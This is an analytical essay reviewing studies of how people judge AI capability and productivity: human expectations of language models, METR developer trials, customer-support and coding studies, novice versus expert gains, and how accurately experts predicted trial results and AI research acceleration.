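Nobody can test a model on every task, so people try a few and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 sets that researchers use to test models, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

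For most random pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one didn't change anyone's belief about whether it could answer the other. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy is little evidence of whether a model can do arithmetic. When beliefs did change, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. People seem to judge AI roughly as they judge each other. Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do school arithmetic, so people expect the same of a model.

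Language models often break this rule. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly calculated an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also worked out one football player's position after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

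A better model can therefore lead people to make more mistakes. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. She trusts the first model only with arithmetic, and all its answers are right. She trusts the second with all 300 questions, and 100 of its answers are wrong. The second model also gives her 100 more correct answers, so whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

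To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is how likely the person thinks a correct answer is, from 0 to 1. The score is high when people trust right answers and doubt wrong ones. α sets how much wrong answers matter. A user with a given α should rely on the model only if b is at least α ÷ (1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers then divided the average score by its highest possible value.

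GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the best score at 99% was 0.392, for the much weaker Alpaca, and a gap this small might be due to chance in a sample of 500 question pairs. The score at 99% depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers. The figures imply that people gave wrong answers from either model a little over a 60% chance of being right. The evidence that people trust wrong answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they trust them more when the model is better.

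The beliefs in this comparison are also the small language model's predictions of what people would think after seeing a single answer to a test question. A lawyer who has used the same tool for a year has seen thousands of answers and may know its weaknesses much better.

### When people trust AI too little

GPT-4's advice in the brand case was bad, so the case couldn't show whether consultants reject good advice. To detect when experts reject good advice, researchers need to compare experts alone, AI alone, and experts with AI on the same cases.

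Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly on her own. An AI model reads 90 correctly, including 15 of the 20 she gets wrong, but it misreads five that she gets right. If she reads 82 correctly with the model's advice, she must have rejected at least eight of its 15 useful corrections. If she had accepted more than seven, she would have scored above 82 even after following all five of its bad suggestions. A hospital that saw only the rise from 80 to 82 might conclude that the model was barely useful.

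The study by Vafa and colleagues suggests one way people come to trust AI too little. Their model predicted that people would change their beliefs 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one. People who see a language model fail an easy question also tend to doubt that it can answer a hard one. This is sensible when judging a person, but a language model can get a simple question about colour wrong and still be good at chemistry.

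Researchers may also not know what AI can do. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) present cases in which the model contributed new steps to research, and claim that many scientists are unaware of such abilities. Several members of the team work for OpenAI, which sells the model, and a collection of successes can't show how many scientists underrate it. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* suggests that even people who use AI may get less from it than they could, because they stop once the work seems good enough.

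### Can people tell where AI helps more?

People might overestimate AI in general and still know which tasks suit it best. METR's first trial gave some support for this, since developers showed no slowdown on tasks where they had forecast large savings. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for the same pattern in METR's second trial by grouping tasks according to how much time developers had forecast AI would save.

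| Forecast saving | Measured time saving |
|---|---|
| At least 60 minutes | 12% |
| Less than 60 minutes | 5% |
| All tasks | 6% |

AI saved more time where developers expected it to, but the evidence for this is weak. TFD's first attempt, which used the forecast saving in minutes, gave odd results. TFD then chose the 60-minute threshold after some experimentation, partly because higher thresholds produced larger differences. The post also gives no confidence intervals, so the difference between 12% and 5% could easily be chance.

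Whether a task meets the threshold also depends on its length as well as on how much AI helps. A forecast saving of 10% on a ten-hour task counts as large because it is 60 minutes, while 90% on a one-hour task doesn't because it is only 54 minutes. A cleaner test would group tasks by the percentage of time that developers expected to save.

Even if developers ranked their tasks correctly, they probably overestimated how much time AI would save. The average measured saving of 12% amounts to an hour only on a task that takes more than eight hours, so a forecast of at least an hour on a shorter task was higher than that average. Someone with this kind of judgement could choose sensibly which tasks to try with AI first, but shouldn't use the forecasts to set deadlines.

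The tasks that developers withheld from the trial were often the ones where they expected AI to help most, which makes the trial's result harder to interpret. TFD roughly calculates that if half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the upper end of those observed, the overall saving would be 20% rather than 6%. But TFD chose assumptions that favour a high figure and doesn't present 20% as a best guess.

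### When a new model comes out

An accurate impression of what AI can do may be wrong a few months later. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a test of research-level mathematics. By September 2026, about a year later, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The corrections are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

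Unfavourable impressions of AI probably last longer than favourable ones, because people who give up on it for a task after a failure don't see when a new model could do the job. Those who use it for a task every week will eventually notice if it stops working well.

Users still need to check AI's work as models improve. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has overtaken experts on many short, clearly specified tasks but still has weaknesses, including poor reliability over long tasks. A user who has learned where one model fails may also find that its successor makes different mistakes.

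### Testing your own judgement

People can find out how well they judge AI by making predictions and checking them.

1. Draw about 40 tasks at random from recent work, including ones that seem unsuitable for AI. Finished tasks with a known correct result are best, as long as the AI can't see that result.
2. Decide what counts as success, then write down the probability that AI will achieve it on each task.
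3. Run every task with AI. Someone who hasn't seen the predictions should check whether each result is correct, separately from how well it reads.
4. Compare the predictions with the results.
5. Repeat the test whenever a new model comes out.

An engineer might get these results:

| Predicted chance of success | Tasks | AI succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
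| 20% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Her predictions put the three groups in the right order but exaggerate the differences between them. She trusts AI too much on the tasks she considers easy for it and too little on the ones she considers hard. If she had given AI only the tasks in the first group, she would have missed 11 others that it could do.

The Brier score measures this kind of error. It is the average, over all tasks, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. The engineer scores 0.25. She would have scored 0.23 if she had predicted AI's overall success rate of 65% for every task, and 0.22 if she had predicted 75%, 60% and 50% for the three groups. She could use these three percentages as her starting estimates next time, though fresh tasks would give a fairer test of whether they improve her predictions.

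Forty tasks give only rough estimates. If AI's true success rate in the last group were 20%, it would still succeed on at least five of the ten tasks about one time in thirty. A team that does similar work can pool its tasks to get more reliable estimates, but should keep each person's predictions separate, since one colleague may be overconfident and another too cautious.

When a new model comes out, the engineer should rerun the old tasks, especially the 14 that AI failed, and add some new ones. The old tasks show what has changed, and the new ones test whether the prompts work beyond familiar examples. She should write down new predictions first so that she can also check whether her judgement of what AI can do is still accurate.

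## Whether novices or experienced workers gain more

Early studies mostly found that novices and weaker workers gained the most from AI, but some later ones found that experienced or more capable people gained more. The results conflict partly because the tools and tasks differ, and partly because researchers use "experience" to mean different things.

### The early finding

The most detailed evidence that novices gain most comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' software questions by chat. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies that the workers could use, edit or ignore.

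The company introduced the assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people trained staff to use it, so members of the same team got access in different months. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the change in each worker's output after getting access with the change among workers who didn't have it. Access raised the number of problems a worker resolved per hour by 15%, from an average of about two. A simpler comparison gives 24%, but part of that difference arises because stronger workers were more likely to get access.

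| Workers when they got AI | Change in problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by skill | +0.5 (36%) |
| Highest fifth by skill | No significant change |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No effect |

Skill here combines a worker's speed, share of problems resolved and customer ratings over the previous three months. Once they had AI, the most skilled workers resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and received slightly lower customer ratings.

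Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that output also rose among the top third of workers. If luck in the earlier scores had exaggerated the weakest workers' gains, as it could have in the consulting experiment, the best workers' output should have fallen.

Other early studies also found that less skilled workers gained more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an online experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), in which ChatGPT helped people finish professional writing tasks faster, with less skilled writers accounting for most of the improvement. Below-average consultants also improved most on the product exercise run by Dell'Acqua and colleagues.

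*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three experiments at different companies, with a total of 4,867 software developers. Those who used GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, giving a confidence interval of about 6% to 46%, so comparisons between subgroups are imprecise. According to MIT Sloan, more senior developers gained 8% to 13%, and less experienced ones gained more.

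Demirer told MIT Sloan that junior developers' larger gains could be partly because they were more likely to take up the tool. Suppose Copilot raises every user's output by 20%, and 80% of juniors but only 50% of seniors use it. A company that compared everyone it had offered the tool with everyone it hadn't would find gains of 16% for juniors and 10% for seniors, even though the tool helps users in both groups equally. The researchers also couldn't see the code, so they don't know whether juniors' extra work was as good as their earlier work.

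### Why a novice might gain more

One explanation is that AI passes on what good workers already know. Developers trained the support assistant on the company's own chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. It could therefore suggest questions and reassuring replies that a good worker would have used anyway. After the company introduced it, weaker workers' messages became more like those of stronger ones.

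New staff also seem to have learned from the suggestions. Technical failures sometimes cut off the assistant for minutes or hours. During these outages, workers who had used it for about three months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had used it for only one month were hardly faster. The improvement appeared among people who had followed many suggestions early on, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy.

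Gains also look smaller as percentages when the baseline is high. The weakest fifth of support workers gained half a problem per hour, or 36%, so they must have previously resolved about 1.4 an hour. For someone who already resolves three an hour, the same gain would be 17%. This can't explain why the best support workers gained nothing, but it's a reason to check the absolute figures when a study reports a larger percentage gain for novices.

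AI can slow down people who are already fast at a task. Suppose that getting an answer from AI and checking it takes anyone 30 minutes. A novice who would need 90 minutes without AI becomes three times as fast, an experienced worker who would need 36 minutes becomes 1.2 times as fast, and a specialist who would need 25 minutes becomes 0.83 times as fast. The specialist could avoid this by working without AI, but only if she realises that it is slowing her down.

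In customer support, the strongest workers followed more and more of the assistant's suggestions, even though the quality of their chats slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these workers may have accepted adequate replies to save the effort of writing better ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at Alibaba, also found that AI disrupted the work of top-performing support staff.

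### Studies in which stronger workers gained more

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite pattern among small-business owners in Kenya. Their experiment, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly assigned some of 640 owners a business adviser based on GPT-4. The published version of the paper reports no clear average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

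The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which advice they followed. A support worker can often see within minutes whether a suggested reply has helped, and the assistant's suggestions came from people who were good at that job. An owner who asks how to increase sales gets a list of plausible ideas and has to know her customers well enough to pick the right one.

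In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million code changes by 160,097 developers on GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of the Python functions in the United States. American developers new to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

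Daniotti and colleagues compared each American developer's output across quarters. A rise in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with a 3.6% increase in commits overall and a 6.2% increase for senior developers. Early-career developers used AI more but showed no significant increase. Senior developers also tried more code libraries they hadn't used before. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

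This result seems to contradict the Copilot experiments, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Nobody randomly assigned how much AI developers used, and a senior developer might use more of it in quarters when she has more to build. Commit counts also miss some improvements. A beginner who can now take on harder problems, but makes as many commits as before, would show no gain. Classifier errors probably make all the estimates too low.

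A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shouldn't count as evidence for either side. Toner-Rodgers reported that an AI tool had helped the best materials scientists far more than their colleagues, but MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

### Why agents may favour experts

A programmer can judge the line or two that an autocomplete tool suggests almost at once, but a coding agent may make dozens of changes before anyone looks at them. The agent's user has to describe the job well enough at the start and recognise mistakes at the end, and both are easier for someone who understands the work.

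The table shows how much this can matter in a hypothetical job. It uses the previous section's formula for the average time when someone tries AI first.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 120 minutes | 360 minutes |
| Instructing the agent and checking its work | 30 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Chance that the agent succeeds | 80% | 40% |
| Average time when trying the agent first | 54 minutes | 286 minutes |
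| Speed multiplier | 2.2x | 1.3x |
| Time saved | 66 minutes | 74 minutes |

The expert has by far the larger multiplier, but the novice saves slightly more time because the job takes her so long by hand. A study could accurately report that either one gains more. A novice who never noticed a failure would spend 70 minutes on each job and believe the agent had made her five times as fast, but 60% of her work would be faulty.

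Data from users of AI agents fit the idea that knowledge helps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript, rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, and judged whether the session had succeeded. A "verified success" also needed at least one firm sign, such as passing tests. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value and subject, the month, and whether the user worked in software.

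| Outcome | Novices | Intermediates to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a user seems to need a working knowledge of the subject but not mastery. Experts also got more work out of each prompt, with Claude typically taking 12 actions for an expert and five for a novice.

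These figures show who succeeds with an agent, but Anthropic has no data on how users would have done without one, so the figures can't show who gains more. For example, if novices would have succeeded 2% of the time without Claude and experts 25%, Claude would have added 13 percentage points for novices and at most 8 for experts. Claude also judged expertise and success from the same transcript, so users may have seemed more knowledgeable because their sessions went smoothly.

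Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of Cursor users, who worked at 1,000 organisations according to the trade site LeadDev. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) summarises the results on the blog of Cursor, which has an interest in them. Junior developers were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from the agent. Each additional standard deviation of experience was associated with an acceptance rate for agent code about 6% above the average.

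RDEL's newsletter article *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that experienced developers were also more likely to have the agent plan before it wrote code, and that people who planned first accepted more of its work. This supports the idea that experts give agents better instructions, but Schulz points out that senior developers may simply have better-defined tasks. Accepting more code also doesn't show that someone saved more time. Sarkar's study also found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became Cursor's default, but the summary doesn't break this gain down by experience.

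Agents can't fully explain the conflicting results. Daniotti and colleagues' data end in 2024, before coding agents were common, and the business adviser in Kenya only gave advice. In both cases, as with agents, the user had to judge the output without much help. If future agents need less direction and make fewer mistakes, experts may lose some of their advantage. Anthropic proposes tracking the gap in success rates to see whether this happens.

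### Three meanings of experience

Whether a programmer counts as experienced depends on which kind of experience a study measures. Someone with 20 years in the job may be working in an unfamiliar language and using an agent for the first time.

| Meaning | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Years in the trade | A smaller gain if AI mainly supplies general skills; a larger one if the user has to direct and check it |
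| Familiarity with this material | A smaller gain, because the work already goes quickly without AI |
| Practice with AI | A gain that grows with use, until the user has learned what the tool can do |

The studies often mix different meanings of experience. In the customer support study, time on the job brings both general skill with customers and knowledge of one company's software. Daniotti and colleagues count years on GitHub, so a veteran programmer who opened an account last month would look like a beginner. Otis and colleagues group business owners by how well their businesses were doing, not by experience.

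The evidence is clearest for the prediction that AI helps less with familiar tasks. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. In customer support, AI shortened chats about payroll and account access, which made up half of all chats, by four to five minutes, but it helped most with moderately rare problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that workers already knew how to solve the common ones. With very rare problems, the assistant had few past chats to learn from and sometimes made no suggestion.

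The Claude Code results don't contradict this, even though people who knew more about a task succeeded more often. Knowing more about a task also helps people work without AI. If it improves their unaided work more than their work with AI, they gain less from AI than people who know less.

Years of programming experience matter less than one might expect in Anthropic's data. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Expertise here refers to the task, so an accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which rules a script has to enforce counts as an expert, while a senior engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner. However, a job title is only a rough guide to years of programming, and the figures again measure success rather than productivity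 gains.

Practice with the support assistant seems to have mattered little. Most of the gain came in the first month, and it rose slightly in the second and then stayed level. Workers who followed the most suggestions at the start gained close to 25% and those who followed the fewest gained 10%, though the suggestions may have suited some people's work better. Long-serving workers followed fewer suggestions than new ones at first (30% against 37%) but caught up within five months. Choosing between suggested replies takes less learning than managing several AI agents, so practice may matter more with current tools. METR's first trial included too few long-time Cursor users to test this.

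A study could separate the effect of task familiarity from the effects of work experience and practice with AI by having the same people do familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and randomly assigning when they may use AI. Each person's years of experience would then be the same in every condition, and their practice with AI would be nearly the same.

### What each person's impression leaves out

A specialist may first try AI on familiar work, because she can easily tell whether the result is right. But AI is likely to save her the least time there. Suppose she spends 30 hours a week on familiar work, which AI doesn't speed up, and 10 hours on unfamiliar work, which AI lets her finish in half the time. If she tests AI only on familiar work, she will conclude that it saves her no time, although it could save her five hours a week.

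The specialist's new colleague finds all 40 hours of the work unfamiliar and saves 20 of them. If their manager uses the colleague's report to set the specialist's deadlines, he will expect the specialist to save four times as much time as she can. The colleague will probably save less time as she learns to do more of the work quickly without AI.

Beginners also find it hard to separate AI's help from their own learning. New support workers resolved about 1.8 problems an hour, whether or not they had AI. Those who never got it reached about 2.5 after eight to ten months. Suppose a worker who has had AI from the start resolves three an hour by then. She has improved by 67% since her first week and may credit AI with all of it, but she is only 20% ahead of colleagues who learned without it. If she works almost as fast as usual during an AI outage, she may make the opposite mistake and decide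 that AI adds little, even though she learned some of her methods from its suggestions.

A team that wants to know how much an AI tool helps should try it with both new and experienced staff, on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and weight the results by how much of each kind of work the team does. Averaging volunteers' impressions won't give that weighting if most of them are specialists or most are beginners.

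No study appears to have timed both novices and experienced workers, asked them for estimates, and compared how far off each group was. The closest evidence looks at people's practice with AI or knowledge of it. Yu and colleagues found that frequent AI users were no better at forecasting time savings on short tasks, and Fernandes and colleagues found that people who claimed more technical understanding of AI were slightly more overconfident about their test scores.

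Comparing METR's experienced developers with the Copilot freelancers can't show whether novices or experienced workers gain more, because the freelancers weren't necessarily novices. But both groups gave similar estimates of their gains despite very different measured results. If people at every level guess about 1.3x, experts on familiar work would tend to overestimate their gain and novices to underestimate it, even if both were equally good at judging time. A researcher could test this by giving experts and novices the same tasks and checking whether their estimates differ as much as their measured gains.

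## How well experts predicted trial results

People who use an AI tool may overestimate it because they enjoy it or remember its successes. Outside experts who predict a trial's result can't overestimate the tool for those reasons, and some know a lot about AI or productivity research. In two trials, researchers collected experts' predictions before anyone knew the results.

### Predictions of METR's first trial

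METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict how much AI would speed up the developers in its 2025 trial. The economists were mostly academics and PhD students, and the machine-learning experts came from leading AI companies and universities. Becker and colleagues report that, on average, the economists expected AI to reduce the time developers took by 39%, and the machine-learning experts expected a 38% reduction. In the trial, developers took 19% longer with AI.

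The experts received an introduction to open-source development and AI coding tools, a description of how METR recruited developers and assigned tasks, and a table of the projects' size, age and popularity. They also knew that developers could choose not to use AI even when it was allowed. METR was partway through the trial, so its staff didn't know the result either.

Some of the information METR gave the experts was incomplete or wrong. METR called the developers experienced but didn't say how long they had worked on their projects, and their familiarity with the code later turned out to be a likely cause of the slowdown. It also said that 25% of them had used Cursor, when the final figure was 44%. If that error affected the experts' predictions, it should have made them less optimistic.

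The experts disagreed widely:

| Predicted time change | Economists | Machine-learning experts |
|---|---|---|
| Largest saving | −80.0% | −88.9% |
| 25th percentile | −56.0% | −55.5% |
| Median | −37.5% | −33.3% |
| 75th percentile | −26.3% | −20.2% |
| Smallest saving or largest slowdown | +81.8% | 0% |

None of the 54 machine-learning experts expected AI to slow developers down, and the most optimistic expected them to work nine times as fast with it. At least one economist did expect a slowdown but greatly overestimated it, predicting that tasks would take 82% longer.

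Published research may have misled the experts. Becker and colleagues cite the 56% time saving in the 2022 Copilot trial and a 21% saving in another programming experiment. These average 38.5%, almost exactly what the experts predicted, though that may be a coincidence. An expert who relied on the published results would have had little reason to expect a slowdown.

### The payment rule

METR paid the experts according to their accuracy:

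payment = max(0, $50 × (1 − (true multiplier − guessed multiplier)²))

Experts could earn up to $50 for their predictions, or up to $100 for about a third of them. A prediction of −39% is a speed multiplier of 1.64x, and the measured result was 0.84x. The difference is 0.80, and its square, 0.64, is the share of the maximum lost, so an expert with a $50 maximum who guessed 1.64x would earn $18. A guess of 1x, meaning no effect, would earn about $49. At least a quarter of each group guessed above 1.84x, which would earn nothing.

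A payment rule is "proper" if people can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Without the minimum payment of zero, METR's rule would reward people for reporting the probability-weighted average of the multipliers they considered possible. The minimum changes this because a guess that is wrong by 3 earns zero, the same as a guess that is wrong by 1.

Suppose an expert sees a 70% chance that the multiplier is 1.2x and a 30% chance that it is 3x. Her expected multiplier is 1.74x. If she reports 1.74x, she earns $35 when the truth is 1.2x and nothing when it is 3x, or about $25 on average. If she reports 1.2x, she has a 70% chance of earning the full $50, or $35 on average. She therefore earns more on average by ignoring the possibility of a large speedup.

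Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the rule isn't proper and say they chose it for simplicity. Without the minimum, the expert who predicted 9x would have owed METR about $3,280.

The rule probably doesn't explain why the experts were too optimistic. The minimum can push guesses up or down, depending on which outcome a person considers most likely. The rule also penalises high guesses more than low ones. If AI had made no difference, a guess of 2x would have cost an expert the whole $50, while a guess of 0.5x would have cost only $12.50, although both are wrong by a factor of two.

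### How far off each group was

If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, the economists' average prediction implies 61 minutes with it. At the measured rate, the task takes 119 minutes, or 1.95 times as long as they predicted.

| Who made the estimate | Estimated minutes with AI | Measured minutes | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61 | 119 | 1.95 |
| Machine-learning experts | 62 | 119 | 1.92 |
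| Developers, before the work | 76 | 119 | 1.57 |
| Developers, after the work | 80 | 119 | 1.49 |
| Someone who assumes AI has no effect | 100 | 119 | 1.19 |

A prediction that AI would make no difference would have been more accurate than any group's average prediction. Chance variation in the trial can't explain the experts' error, because even at the lower end of the confidence interval, a 2% slowdown, tasks would have taken 1.67 times as long as the economists predicted.

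The table makes the experts' predictions look slightly more accurate than they were. METR converted each expert's multiplier into a time change before averaging, which reduces the influence of very high guesses, so the experts' average multiplier must have been higher than the 1.64x in the payment example.

The developers knew the code and made a separate forecast for each task, while each expert gave one number for the whole trial. This may be why the developers' forecasts were closer to the result, though they still got the direction of the effect wrong.

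### Predictions of the biology trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether language models helped novices do laboratory work. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 77 people to predict what share of novices would complete the three core tasks, with and without the models. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the forecasters' median answers with the results. The table also includes the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial.

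| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Measured | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters were nearly right about the success rate of novices who had only the internet, but their prediction for novices with the models was three times the actual rate. The median of all 77 forecasts implied that about 21 of the 77 novices with models would succeed. Only four did, and bad luck is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large.

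The virologists predicted the success rates least accurately, but their predicted relative benefit from AI, the smallest of any group, was closest to the measured ratio. The confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes all the predicted ratios in the table. The forecasters clearly expected too many novices to succeed with models, but many of them also expected models to double the success rate, and the trial results don't rule that out.

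The differences between the groups of forecasters are also uncertain, and none was statistically significant in Parry and colleagues' tests. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, superforecasters came first and virologists last in more than 75% of the samples. They also ranked individuals by accuracy on 12 questions about the trial. Of the top 15, ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts.

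AI models' high scores on benchmark tests may have raised expectations. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But a novice in a laboratory has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the steps by hand. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that many experts were surprised by how little the models helped.

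The overestimate also left the trial too small. Hong and colleagues calculated from their assumed success rates that they needed about 75 people per group. With so few successes, a trial of that size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The planners expected novices to find growing human cells hard because people usually learn such skills from a mentor, but the novices without language models did much better than expected. Experts can therefore misjudge what people can do without AI, as well as how much AI helps them.

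After FRI told the forecasters the results, their predictions became more cautious. Their median prediction was that 7% of novices with models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. Of the 65 forecasters who again estimated the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged.

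### Predictions of faster AI research

Some experts have underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that AI made engineering work 1.6x as fast. He estimated that it made overall AI progress, which also depends on computing power, only about 1.15x as fast. According to Todd, the forecasting group AI Futures made a similar estimate of labour productivity.

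The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. METR's central estimate was about 1.5 to 1.7 times what Greenblatt had expected.

However, METR's figure includes every cause of faster progress, and METR attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed, its contribution is 1.6x, still above Greenblatt's range. But if the overall pace is only 1.3x, AI contributes about 1.18x with the same share, and Greenblatt was right. METR's figure is also a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, so it can't settle the question as a trial might.

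Anthropic may have been too cautious as well. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's estimate that AI would double overall progress only if staff productivity gains were roughly ten times what it had observed. If the observed gain was the 4x that staff reported, the required gain would be about 40x. METR's later estimate suggests a much smaller gain may be enough, though this again depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

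In July 2026, Kwa made a higher estimate, that Anthropic's researchers had more than doubled their output. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. METR's November estimate is of the company's overall pace, not individual output, so it can't confirm Kwa's.

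According to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. He also thinks the estimated pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario known for predicting fast progress, in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research.

### Predictions of benchmark scores

Parry and colleagues note that AI has also exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks. This is consistent with the two trials, because a benchmark measures what a model can do on set questions, while a trial measures what people achieve with its help. Correctly predicting that o3 would outscore virologists might have led someone to overestimate how much it would help novices.

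How well someone has predicted benchmark results is therefore weak evidence of how well they can predict productivity. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls between the two kinds of prediction, since it relies partly on how fast the company's models improved on benchmarks.

### What two trials can support

Researchers appear to have collected expert predictions beforehand for only two completed trials of AI assistance. Each had dozens of forecasters, but they had read much of the same research and seen the same benchmark results, so their errors weren't independent. If experts were equally likely to guess too high or too low, they would guess too high in both trials one time in four. Both trials also tested models from 2025.

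Non-experts' predictions were too high in the experiments on short everyday tasks and probably too low among the programmers who only watched a video of Copilot. Other predictions can't be checked yet, such as the 2.5x gain in value that respondents to METR's survey forecast for March 2027.

Research on other kinds of trial makes it more plausible that experts tend to overestimate effects. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzes 53,298 forecasts made from 2020 to 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask others to forecast their results. The forecasts cover 100 projects, and results were available for 66 of them. On average, people predicted larger effects than researchers found, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. If the same holds for AI, an employer could use expert predictions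 to choose which tools to test first, but shouldn't base a budget on the predicted savings.

The two AI trials can't provide a correction factor for expert predictions. One measured time and the other measured success rates, so their errors aren't on the same scale. Dividing all predicted multipliers by 1.95, the economists' error in METR's trial, would turn Greenblatt's 1.15x to 1.3x into a slowdown of 0.59x to 0.67x. That range is even further from METR's estimate of 2x.

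It is also hard to know which expert to believe. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field didn't help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, so confidence isn't a good reason for a manager to believe one prediction about an AI tool over another.

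## Staff estimates in assessments of AI research speed

If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic therefore has a safety threshold for research acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's overall progress. To judge whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic relies partly on asking staff how much faster they work with AI.

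### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic reports its staff polls in system cards, which describe its tests of new models. It polled fewer than 20 people about each of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 130 about Mythos Preview, a more capable model from spring 2026.

In a poll of 18 randomly chosen people, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from the fifth-lowest answer to the fifth-highest, which can be far apart. With 130 people, the interval would cover only about the middle 24 answers. But a larger poll doesn't help if most staff misjudge AI in the same direction.

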